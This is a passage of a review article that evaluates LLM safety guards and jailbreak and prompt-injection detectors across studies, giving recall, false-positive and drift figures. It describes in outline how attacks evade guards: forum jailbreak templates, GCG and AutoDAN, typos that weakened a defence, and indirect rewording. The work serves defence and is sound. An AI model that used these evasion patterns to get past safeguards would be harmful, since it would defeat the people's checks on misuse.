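r<sub>j</sub> = min<sub>i</sub> ( w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> / w<sub>j</sub> ).

A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out of training. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that definition, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features are shortcuts for Llama 3.1 8B and 44% for Gemma 3 27B. For Llama, the percentage falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

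Removing all of these shortcut features from the Llama probe changed average AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin concludes that other features compensate, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the loss on new datasets. Datasets with a single label can't be the whole explanation for that loss, because the gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks and harmless prompts.

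Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, none of which came close to solving the problem:

- Training the probe against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset raised overall accuracy on withheld data by 0.4 points.
- Three ways of reweighting the datasets or attack categories lowered it by 0.5 to 1 point.
- Balancing the two labels made almost no difference.
- Deleting the shortcut features from the Gemma probe raised it by 0.7 points.
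- Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify datasets lowered it by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect.

The last remedy raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps identify attacks, so developers can't simply delete it.

### Llama Guard and PromptGuard on the same prompts

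Fomin ran two of Meta's text guards, Llama Guard 3 and PromptGuard 2, on the same collection. Fomin didn't retrain the guards, and Meta may have trained them on some of the datasets, so this was not a leave-one-dataset-out test for them. Fomin compared each guard with the probe, which had never trained on the dataset being tested, and set the probe's threshold to match the guard's false-positive rate, which was 3.0% for Llama Guard and 0.4% for PromptGuard.

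| Attack type | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at 3.0% | PromptGuard 2 | Probe at 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 20.4% |
| Injections in outside text | 27.4% | 60.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| Password extraction | 15.2% | 54.1% | 100% | 11.5% |

Fomin states in the introduction that the probe detects more injections than either guard at matched false-positive rates. In the table, the probe does outperform Llama Guard, but PromptGuard detects nearly twice as many injections as the probe at the same false-positive rate.

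Several of the low numbers reflect what the guards are designed to detect. Llama Guard's policy covers harmful content, which doesn't include a request for a password in a game. Its jailbreak result is more worrying. The jailbreak row combines about 2,000 attacks from WildJailbreak with 1,034 from Yanismiraoui. Even if Llama Guard missed all 1,034 Yanismiraoui attacks, it caught at most 44% of the WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 97% of plain requests.

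PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate in Meta's own private test, about twice its recall on Fomin's jailbreaks. Chennabasappa and colleagues deliberately built the private test from datasets outside PromptGuard's training distribution, and they left out competing guards because they had selected the data with only PromptGuard in mind. The stricter false-positive rate in Fomin's test probably accounts for some of the difference, but keeping test data out of training clearly doesn't determine how difficult that data will be.

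### Text classifiers that transfer better

In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) found smaller losses in a test closer to ordinary guard models. They trained four text classifiers on a mixture of attack and harmless datasets and withheld nine other datasets completely. The withheld attacks come from jailbreak attempts in ToxicChat, two small collections of jailbreaks that users shared online, and MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests generated by ChatGPT.

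They also ran existing guards on both groups of data, and the table includes three of those guards for comparison. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier | Recall, familiar sources | Recall, withheld sources | False positives, familiar | False positives, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
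| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Random forest | 61.8% | 39.6% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 49.7% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 21.7% | 55.1% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier, lost five points of recall on the withheld attacks, and its AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.976. That is a much smaller drop than any of Fomin's probes had, so large losses on new datasets are not inevitable. DeBERTa also caught more of the withheld attacks than Llama Guard 2, a far larger model.

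Small changes in recall can still matter to an operator. DeBERTa's miss rate rose from 3.7% to 9.0%, and its false-positive rate rose about sevenfold. Restoring the original false-positive rate would require a higher threshold, which would lower recall somewhat. The 9.0% miss rate is also based on only 376 withheld attacks, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 6.5% to 12.4%.

The withheld sources also resembled some of the training data. The training data included several hundred jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected from the same kinds of websites and in the same period as the two withheld jailbreak collections. It also included requests from AdvBench, which MaliciousInstruct resembles. Zizzo and colleagues removed duplicate prompts, but variants of a well-known jailbreak can easily remain after that step. Fomin's tests covered a wider range of attacks, which may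 explain part of the difference between the two studies.

The guards that the team did not train serve as a check, because the division into familiar and withheld sources has no special meaning for them. On the withheld sources, Llama Guard 2 still lost 24 points of recall, while ProtectAI v2 gained 33. Changes of this size can come from the content of the datasets, regardless of what a classifier trained on, so it is impossible to tell how much of DeBERTa's five-point loss comes from withholding the data. Fomin's comparison is better suited to this question because it tests a single source with and without that source in training.

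In the published tables, Azure AI Content Safety, a commercial service, has identical results on familiar and withheld data, with 58.5% recall on each. Its recall on all the data combined is listed as 26.4%, which is impossible if both 58.5% figures are correct. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so the results can't be used as evidence of good transfer.

### Copied test prompts

A simpler explanation for a high benchmark score is contamination, meaning that the training data contains the test prompts or close copies of them. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report in *GuardNet* that ProtectAI v2, a prompt-injection detector, had an F1 of 1.000 on their 50 prompts generated by a language model, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They interpret this as evidence of memorisation.

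A difference in purpose explains the zero at least as well as memorisation does. Half of the JailbreakBench prompts are harmless, and the rest are plain harmful requests with no jailbreak wording. In Fomin's tests, ProtectAI v2 also caught 0% of plain harmful requests, but it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and every attempt at password extraction. Neves and colleagues did not search its training data for copies of the benchmark prompts, so the drop in F1 is their only evidence of memorisation.

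Their reported F1 scores also need careful interpretation. They describe the JailbreakBench scores as the best over all thresholds, but a threshold that flags all 200 prompts would already give an F1 of 0.667, so the zero must come from a fixed threshold. Their system, GuardNet, fell from 0.92 on the generated prompts to 0.714 on JailbreakBench, barely better than flagging everything. It caught 85% of the harmful requests there but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones.

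*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports a more direct check on a small Russian and English guard. After training it, the developers searched the training corpus for word sequences that also appear in their benchmarks. The overlap was 3.2% for ToxicChat, 21.3% for the prompts in Aegis 2.0 and at least 27.1% for a Russian prompt-injection set. For S-Eval, a large set of attacks, the overlap was 10.0%, all of it in one category of jailbreaks that use public templates.

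The guard caught 99.6% of the attacks in that category, but removing the category lowered recall on S-Eval only from 0.806 to 0.784. Although contamination was widespread, removing overlapping prompts from the other benchmarks the team rescored changed the results by at most 0.017.

This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, the search could not detect translated or disguised copies. It found only 0.07% overlap for the English prompt-injection set, even though that set is a translation of the Russian one, which overlaps heavily. Second, deleting copies from a test doesn't change the guard's training, so the remaining prompts may still resemble its training prompts in style and structure.

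*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows that a detector can catch nearly all the unfamiliar attacks in a benchmark it trained on, yet miss nearly all the attacks in a benchmark from another source. The study covers detectors that screen the data an AI agent receives from its tools, so its recall figures don't apply directly to users' jailbreaks. One of these detectors, PIGuard, trained on 1,116 examples from BIPIA, a prompt-injection benchmark. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 97.9% of BIPIA's injections overall and 95.1% of those whose attack text was not in its training data. On AgentDojo, a benchmark from a different source, it caught 2.1%.

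Memorised attack text was also little help in a new setting. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attacks in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside product listings in a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of cases with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of cases with the others. The best detector on AgentDojo, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of that benchmark's injections. Liu found no AgentDojo text in the detector's training data, which did include other instructions hidden in documents and tool outputs. For these detectors, training on similar kinds of input seems to have mattered more than training on the same attacks.

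## Tests with newly written prompts

Outsiders often cannot retrain a guard to leave a dataset out of its training, but they can test the finished guard on unpublished prompts. If recall falls, the guard may work best on prompts similar to those in public datasets. But the new prompts may also be harder, or their labels more open to dispute.

### Accuracy and recall on 145 new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Richard Young tested ten open guard models on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets: JailbreakBench, Shen and colleagues' forum jailbreaks, another set of jailbreaks, and everyday questions from OpenAssistant. The other 145 were new. Qwen3Guard 8B labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

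These percentages are accuracy scores, which also count correct labels on harmless prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore gets much higher accuracy on the public prompts, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both groups.

Recalculating recall requires the number of harmful prompts in each group, but the dataset table is inconsistent. Its rows add up to 1,545 prompts, 610 of them harmless, while its total row lists 1,445 and 510. The error analysis fits the smaller total, as it implies 800 harmful and 500 harmless public prompts, and 135 harmful and 10 harmless new ones.

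For WildGuard, the calculation goes as follows:

1. It labelled 87.1% of the 1,300 public prompts correctly, or about 1,132.
2. It labelled 91.8% of all 510 harmless prompts correctly, or about 468. Up to 10 of these could be new prompts, so between 458 and 468 are public.
3. Subtracting these from 1,132 leaves 664 to 674 of the 800 harmful public prompts, a recall of 83–84%.
4. It labelled 41.5% of the 145 new prompts correctly, or about 60. Up to 10 of these could be harmless, so it caught 50 to 60 of the 135 harmful ones, a recall of 37–44%.

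The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

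Llama Guard 3 catches about one in five harmful prompts in both the public and the newly written groups. Its accuracy is 26 points lower on the new prompts almost entirely because the public group also includes harmless prompts, which it nearly always passes. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain when measured by recall. Qwen3Guard misses about 10% of the harmful public prompts and about two-thirds of the new ones.

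Granite Guardian 3.3 catches about as many of the new prompts as version 3.2 and far more of the public ones. It also mislabels 12% of harmless prompts, compared with 34% for version 3.2. These results don't support Young's suggestion that version 3.2 may be a better choice against new attacks because its accuracy falls least. A small drop is of little value to an operator if recall was already low on the public prompts.

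### Disputed labels and hand-picked attacks

Many of the new prompts place a request in an ordinary professional or personal setting, and some of the labels are hard to defend. Young's examples of prompts that a guard should refuse include a question about which household chemicals one should never mix and a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but this only shows that they applied the same standard. Llama Guard's policy has no category for refund rules, so it is right under that policy to pass the customer's message.

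Results for the 28 prompts with a business setting raise the same doubt. The small Llama Guard 3 1B did best on them, flagging 25%. But it also flagged 36% of harmless prompts, so there is little sign that it recognised the business prompts as harmful.

Young acknowledges that the prompts may be biased towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. Choosing such prompts makes sense when looking for weaknesses, but the resulting miss rate doesn't estimate how often a guard misses real users' attacks. The sample of 145 prompts is also small. Its sampling error, about 8 points either way, is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop but large enough to hide modest differences between guards. Young names contamination as a possible cause of the drop and concedes that the results can't distinguish it from a shift in the kind of prompt.

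The average miss rates by source are more informative, because the same guards met all the prompts under the same conditions.

| Source | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, by subject | 7.8–24.4% |
| Forum jailbreaks | 45.9% |
| Second public set of jailbreaks | 45.0% |
| New prompts, five listed categories | 73.8–87.8% |

On average, the guards missed forum jailbreaks two to six times as often as JailbreakBench's plain requests. An operator who relied on the JailbreakBench rate would have badly underestimated how often the guards missed jailbreaks written by real people. However, the two sets of prompts differ in form as well as origin, and some forum templates contain no harmful request, so a content guard may be right to pass them.

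The 45.9% may also be too low. Young gives a total error rate of 56.9% on the forum jailbreaks, all of which count as harmful. The extra 11 points presumably come from outputs without a usable verdict, which are also misses if the operator's system lets the prompts through.

### Handwritten prompts with clear labels

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) reduces disputes over labels by leaving out borderline prompts. Its content test has 1,100 clearly harmful prompts, 100 in each of eleven categories, and 300 clearly harmless ones. Two of the researchers approved every prompt. The paper compares specialised guards with general chat models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful.

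The leading specialised guards were Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode, which caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts, Granite Guardian 3.3 (93.1%) and WildGuard (92.5%). None of the three flagged more than 0.3% of the harmless prompts. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard would have caught 82.3% of the harmful prompts, fewer than Granite Guardian or WildGuard. Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4% and Google's ShieldGemma 2B caught 18.3%. In a companion test on chatbot replies, Qwen3Guard reached 95.8%.

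These totals combine 300 prompts that the team wrote, 420 from published safety datasets such as HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, and 380 that a language model generated. Recall differs considerably between the three groups.

| Guard | Published | Handwritten | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 97.9% | 91.0% | 94.7% |
| WildGuard | 96.7% | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 96.0% | 87.0% | 94.7% |
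| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 92.9% | 81.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 80.6% | 52.0% | 73.6% |

All 24 systems in this test caught a smaller share of the handwritten prompts than of the published ones, with a median difference of about 11 percentage points. WildGuard missed 3.3% of the published prompts and 15.0% of the handwritten ones. Recall on published prompts therefore overstated recall on prompts by new authors, even though the labels were clear and the requests were undisguised.

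Differences in subject matter explain very little of this. Thirty of the published prompts are about harm to children, which most guards detect easily, and the team wrote no new prompts on that subject. Removing those 30 would lower Llama Guard 4's recall on published prompts by at most 1.5 points.

Familiarity with the published datasets may explain part of the difference, but the general chat models, which were not built as guards, also did worse on the handwritten prompts. GPT-5.2, for example, caught 93.5% of the published prompts and 81.8% of the handwritten ones. The handwritten prompts are therefore probably somewhat harder in themselves, perhaps because Waibl and colleagues aimed for a wide range of topics.

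WildGuard lost about 12 points here and roughly 40 in Young's test, so novelty alone seems unlikely to explain most of Young's drop. How the prompts were chosen and labelled probably matters more. *BELLS-O* doesn't show what happens in deployment, because it includes no deployment traffic and real users send many borderline prompts.

### Detectors that catch jailbreaks but miss plain requests

An earlier benchmark from the same project tested detectors separately on plain and disguised requests. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) collected 990 plain prompts, ranging from harmless to harmful, and produced more than 5,000 jailbreak versions.

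The two recall columns in the summary table appear to be swapped, so the table needs correcting before use. In the detailed results for plain requests, Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, averages 66.5% over eleven subjects, but the summary table lists that same figure under disguised requests. The other systems' results show the same pattern.

With the columns switched back, LLM Guard, a toolkit from ProtectAI, caught about 80% of jailbreaks and under 1% of plain harmful requests. Meta's Prompt Guard caught 54.5% of jailbreaks and 4.9% of plain requests. Like the ProtectAI detector that missed every plain request in Fomin's tests, both detect the form of an attack. An operator who used LLM Guard alone and judged it by its score on jailbreaks would expect it to miss one harmful prompt in five. But it would miss nearly all plain requests, which could be most of the harmful prompts in the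 traffic.

Detectors of this kind can also do well on old jailbreaks and badly on new ones. *BELLS-O* includes 1,364 of the forum jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected, along with a new set built from 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues applied the same jailbreak techniques to both kinds of request and labelled each prompt by its content. The table includes GPT-5.2 for comparison. The 18% for Prompt Guard 2 is calculated from its results for each technique.

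| System | Recall, forum jailbreaks | Recall, new jailbreaks | False positives, new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 97.5% | 85.7% | 53.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 93.1% | 18% | 12.9% |
| PIGuard | 91.8% | 53.5% | 52.3% |
| LLM Guard | 72.0% | 55.7% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.2% | 84.4% | 7.8% |

Prompt Guard 2 missed 7% of the forum jailbreaks but about 82% of the new ones. PIGuard and LLM Guard caught just over half of the new jailbreaks, but they flagged harmless requests in the same disguises about equally often, so on this set they couldn't tell harmful content from harmless content. The forum collection can't reveal this weakness because the part used in this test has no harmless prompts.

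GPT-5.2 had nearly the same recall on both sets. It judged content, so some of the forum prompts it let through may be empty templates. The difference between judging content and detecting jailbreaks also helps reconcile *BELLS-O* with Young's results. Most of Young's guards look for harmful content and missed almost half of the forum jailbreaks, while three of the four dedicated detectors in the table caught over 90%.

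The new set has its own bias, because its mix of jailbreak techniques doesn't reflect how often attackers use each one. The team gave eight of the thirteen techniques about the same number of prompts each and split one more share of that size among the other five. Average recall on the set therefore measures how broadly a detector covers the techniques.

### Synthetic prompts can be easier or harder

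Researchers often use language models to produce new test prompts cheaply, but these prompts may be easier to detect than human writing. In *BELLS-O*, the synthetic prompts were slightly easier than the rest for 20 of the 24 systems, and the median difference across all systems was 2.8 points. The result depends on which human prompts are used for comparison. For all five guards in the table by origin, the synthetic prompts were easier to detect than the handwritten ones and harder than the published ones.

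The choice of model used to generate test prompts can also distort the results. In an early run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of the other systems. Waibl and colleagues had generated the synthetic prompts with another Mistral model and suspected that the small model was picking up on that model's style. After they had a different model paraphrase the synthetic prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little. Only 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts had changed, so a three-point drop overall means a drop of roughly nine points on those prompts.

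In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) produced synthetic text that was much harder to detect than collected text. They had language models reply to real Reddit threads as invented users, each with an age, interests and a way of provoking people. On average, four moderation systems detected 31.1% of the resulting abusive comments, compared with 63.2% of the comments in CADD, an existing dataset of online abuse. For trolling, they detected an average of 13.5% of the synthetic comments, compared with 24.2% and 28.7% of the comments in two existing datasets.

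These are forum comments, so the percentages are weak evidence of recall on chatbot prompts. The systems tested were the first two versions of Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's Perspective, and trolling isn't clearly within what Llama Guard is meant to catch. Lee and colleagues also note that safety training may keep the generating models from writing overt abuse. If so, the models' comments may be hard to detect because they are milder than what people post. To check that the trolling was recognisable, the team gave five annotators a balanced sample of 100 comments, and they told trolling from harmless comments with 88.8% accuracy on average.

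*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for hate speech. Existing moderators averaged an F1 of 0.92 on GPT HateCheck, a synthetic test set, but on a combination of ten human-labelled datasets, OpenAI's tool scored 0.77 and Llama Guard 0.74. These are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for harmful and harmless text, so they can't be converted directly into recall.

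Some of that gap probably comes from the labels. Machlovi and colleagues reduced datasets with very different definitions to two classes, safe and unsafe. One of their examples of unsafe text is a tweet about having eaten yellow snow as a child. A moderator that passes this tweet scores lower on the human-labelled data, even though most operators would not want to block it.

The difficulty of machine-written text depends on the generator, its instructions and the human text used for comparison. An operator therefore can't correct a synthetic recall score by subtracting a standard number of points.

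### Recall on requests that the chat model would answer

Even when measured correctly, recall gives every miss equal weight. If the guard misses a request that the chat model then refuses, the user gets nothing harmful, so the guard matters most for requests the chat model would answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured recall on those requests separately.

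The test uses 647 harmful requests from three curated sets: Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Each request appears in three wordings with the same aim, from indirect to blunt. Language models wrote the alternative wordings and checked that the aim had not changed, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Karne drew eight replies to each prompt from Google's Gemma 4 31B and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied.

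Karne set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations. The false-positive rate therefore reflects real use, even though the harmful requests are curated. The last two columns group the indirect requests by how the chat model responded.

| Guard | Recall, blunt | Recall, indirect | Indirect, refused | Indirect, answered |
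|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94% | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 99% | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 76% | 59% | 63% | 55% |

Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 94% on blunt requests to 15% on indirect ones, although only the wording changed. Many curated sets consist mainly of blunt requests, so they test a guard on the requests it detects best. They can also rank guards wrongly, since gpt-oss-safeguard came last on blunt requests and first on indirect ones.

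All four guards caught a smaller share of the requests the chat model answered than of those it refused, although the difference was small for gpt-oss-safeguard on indirect wording. Llama Guard 3 caught only 4% of the indirect requests the chat model answered. Raising the false-positive rate to 10% reduced the imbalance, but the guards still caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones on average.

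Karne tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors, including three that read the chat model's activations. In 15 of the pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. An operator who multiplied two monitors' published miss rates to estimate how often both would miss an attack would therefore usually get too low a number.

These results can't give a miss rate for real traffic, because the test doesn't measure how often users word harmful requests indirectly. They also depend on the chat model, although the main findings held when Karne replaced Gemma with Qwen3 32B.

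Retraining helped, but it also showed that a new test set can mislead when it comes from the same process as the training data. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless prompts in all three wordings. Recall on held-out indirect requests that the model answers rose from 24% to 89%, and mean recall on 24 other benchmarks, including ToxicChat, rose from 44% to 55%. Karne then added harmless training prompts that resemble harmful ones, a common way to reduce false alarms. Recall on the held-out requests was then 91%, but mean recall on the other benchmarks fell back to 44%.

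## Jailbreaks and incidents collected from real use

When researchers write new test prompts, they still decide what an attack looks like. Jailbreaks that people posted online and published records of chatbot failures avoid that problem, but they include only what someone chose to share or report.

### Forum jailbreaks and the safeguards of 2023

Shen and colleagues gathered JailbreakHub's 1,405 jailbreaks between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit communities, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The website FlowGPT supplied 405 jailbreaks, a Reddit community devoted to jailbreaking supplied 225, and the largest Discord source supplied 214.

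Three people checked a sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and their labels agreed with one another almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.925). Their agreement doesn't show how often the users' own tags were right, so it is consistent with Piet and colleagues later finding role-play stories among the jailbreaks.

Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 accounts kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. Reddit and Discord supplied most of the jailbreaks until August 2023, and websites supplied over 75% from September on. Some of the change in the prompts over the year may therefore be due to the shift in platforms.

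To test external safeguards, Shen and colleagues combined the jailbreaks with questions on 13 forbidden subjects and sent them to GPT-3.5. Without an added safeguard, 68.5% of these attacks succeeded on average, and the most effective jailbreak succeeded 99.4% of the time. The table shows how much each safeguard lowered those rates.

| Safeguard | Text it checks | Reduction, average | Reduction, most effective jailbreak |
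|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Reply | 9.1 points | 43.1 points |
| OpenChatKit moderation | Prompt and reply | 3.0 points | 3.1 points |
| NeMo-Guardrails | Prompt | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |

OpenAI's tool stopped about 13% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the other two stopped less than 5%. These figures exclude prompts that GPT-3.5 would have refused anyway, so they are not recall.

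The choice of subjects also kept the reductions small. The 13 subjects include political lobbying and legal, financial and health advice. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of all the questions without a jailbreak. OpenAI's tool is designed to detect content such as violence, hate and harassment, which ordinary legal advice rarely contains.

Even so, with the most effective jailbreak, the tool cut successful answers to health questions by 83 points and successful answers about illegal activity by only 30. Some jailbreaks in the collection tell the chatbot to swear in every sentence, so the tool may have been reacting to the swearing rather than the advice.

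These results are for tools from 2023, and several newer guards do far better on the same kind of prompt. During the study, the average success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 also fell, from 68.5% on the March 2023 version to 10.3% on the November version. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came inside a known jailbreak. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

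Putting typos in 5% of the words weakened that defence, raising average attack success from 10.3% to 38.8%. A test using only the original posts would not have revealed this weakness, although an attacker could exploit it in minutes.

### Ten months of jailbreaks reconstructed from votes

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, published in April 2025, Piet and colleagues tested whether detectors keep working as jailbreaks change. Their benchmark has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. They had no record of how often people used each jailbreak, so they simulated it:

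1. They downloaded 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and kept 76 reusable templates.
2. For each day, they drew ten templates at random. About half of the draws imitated novices, who were more likely to pick a template with many votes. The rest imitated experienced users, who were more likely to pick one that was gaining votes quickly.
3. They added about 900 jailbreaks from JailbreakHub after checking and relabelling them.
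4. They filled the empty slots in the templates with harmful requests from other datasets, using a different request each time.
5. They took the harmless prompts from WildChat.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates, each used roughly 40 times with different requests inserted. Real people wrote the templates, but votes on a website determine how common each one is. The 17% share of jailbreaks in the benchmark is also a design choice and doesn't measure how common they are in real use.

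Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 WildChat prompts, or about 0.3%. The true share may be higher, because they read only the 1,200 prompts for which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a Mistral model's reply.

The benchmark leaves out attacks spread over several messages, jailbreaks written for a single request, and most machine-generated attacks. It also can't show changes in what people ask for, because the team assigned harmful requests to templates at random. It measures distribution shift over time in the wording of popular templates. A low miss rate on the benchmark is not an estimate of the miss rate on real-user traffic.

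### Drift and self-training

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, as a detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. That is still fairly low, but it is about 27 times the rate an operator would have expected from the first month's result.

They then retrained the detector every week in two ways. One version learned from the correct labels for all past prompts, which would be far too expensive for most operators to obtain. In the other, called self-training, the current detector labelled each week's prompts, and the team added those labels to the training data as if they were correct. The table gives miss rates over the whole test period at two false-positive rates.

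| Detector | Misses at 1% false positives | Misses at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly, correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly, own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| PromptGuard | 13.1% | not reported |

Self-training did as well as human labelling, without the cost of labelling. The size of the improvement over the fixed detector is uncertain, because that detector's results have a margin of about 2 points either way over ten runs. The retrained detectors' results varied by less than 0.1 points.

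PromptGuard's 13.1% can't be attributed to drift, because Meta never trained it on this benchmark, while the other three detectors were trained on the benchmark's first month of data. PromptGuard also reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Piet and colleagues had to split long jailbreaks into pieces and use the highest score among them.

Self-training was less reliable under other conditions:

- With one week of initial data instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by a detector that was never retrained.
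- With only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, it missed 2.2%.
- When the team trained only a final classification layer and left the language model unchanged, self-training raised the miss rate from 3.6% to 4.4%.

In all these tests, templates changed gradually enough for a detector from one week to label most of the next week's prompts correctly. Piet and colleagues also tested the continuously retrained detector on new kinds of attack, using 1,200 prompts generated with GCG, which adds an optimised string of often meaningless text, and 1,600 generated with AutoDAN, another automated attack. The detector missed 88% of the GCG prompts and 91% of the AutoDAN prompts, compared with 0.2% of jailbreaks in the main benchmark.

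The alternative, active monitoring, identifies jailbreaks by their effects. When a prompt produces a harmful reply, a language model separates the jailbreak from the request. The system then inserts ten other harmful requests into the same jailbreak and counts the kinds of harm in the replies. If it finds at least five kinds, it classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

This method caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. On the main benchmark, it missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, but 4.1% of those that produced harmful replies. The 4.1% figure measures how well it detects working attacks, but it isn't comparable with the other detectors' miss rates, which count every attempt.

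*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent approach that looks for new attack methods in a series of prompts. It compares the latest prompts with each known attack method and raises an alarm if none fits. The main version uses only the latest 12 prompts and detected 45.8% of the unfamiliar sources. A version that uses the whole history detected 64.8%.

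Adding one of these monitors to PromptGuard 2 or another detector raised the detection rate by 7 to 10 percentage points on attacks that had originally succeeded. However, the method assumes a stream of attack prompts that come from one source at a time. In ordinary traffic, an operator would first have to separate the attacks from everything else. An alarm also doesn't correct a guard's threshold for drift; that correction requires separate statistical methods.

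Popular jailbreak templates can change without a change in harmful prompts in general. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analysed 2.2 million conversations, including those in WildChat. In WildChat, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed roughly constant over time, while the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023, probably because of a model update.

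Creo and colleagues identified jailbreaks by toxicity scores, so a polite request for malware could count as a normal conversation. Their measures of complexity, such as length and variety of vocabulary, could stay the same when one template replaced another. Their results are therefore compatible with the drift that Piet and colleagues found. Still, these results are a reason for caution in applying the rise from 0.2% to 5.5% to guards that judge harmful content, which may depend less on a template's wording.

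### Forum jailbreaks compared with other attacks

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested guards on forum jailbreaks, automated attacks, and attacks spread over several messages. Its main measure is attack success, the share of attacks that get past the guard and also obtain a harmful answer from the chat model. It also reports the share of attacks that each guard lets through, which is the miss rate for a guard that screens prompts.

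A guard model's miss rate can be much higher than the attack success rate measured with the guard in place. The first version of Llama Guard missed 56.3% of forum jailbreaks, but only 6.2% of the attacks succeeded with it in place. The chat model, Llama 3 8B, refused most of them by itself, and only 7.8% succeeded with no guard. Llama Guard caught 44% of these jailbreaks, but mistaking the attack success rate for its miss rate would suggest that it caught 94%.

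The table gives miss rates for four guards that screened prompts before they reached Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | Llama Guard | WildGuard | PromptGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum jailbreaks | 56.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0.9% |
| GCG | 39% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
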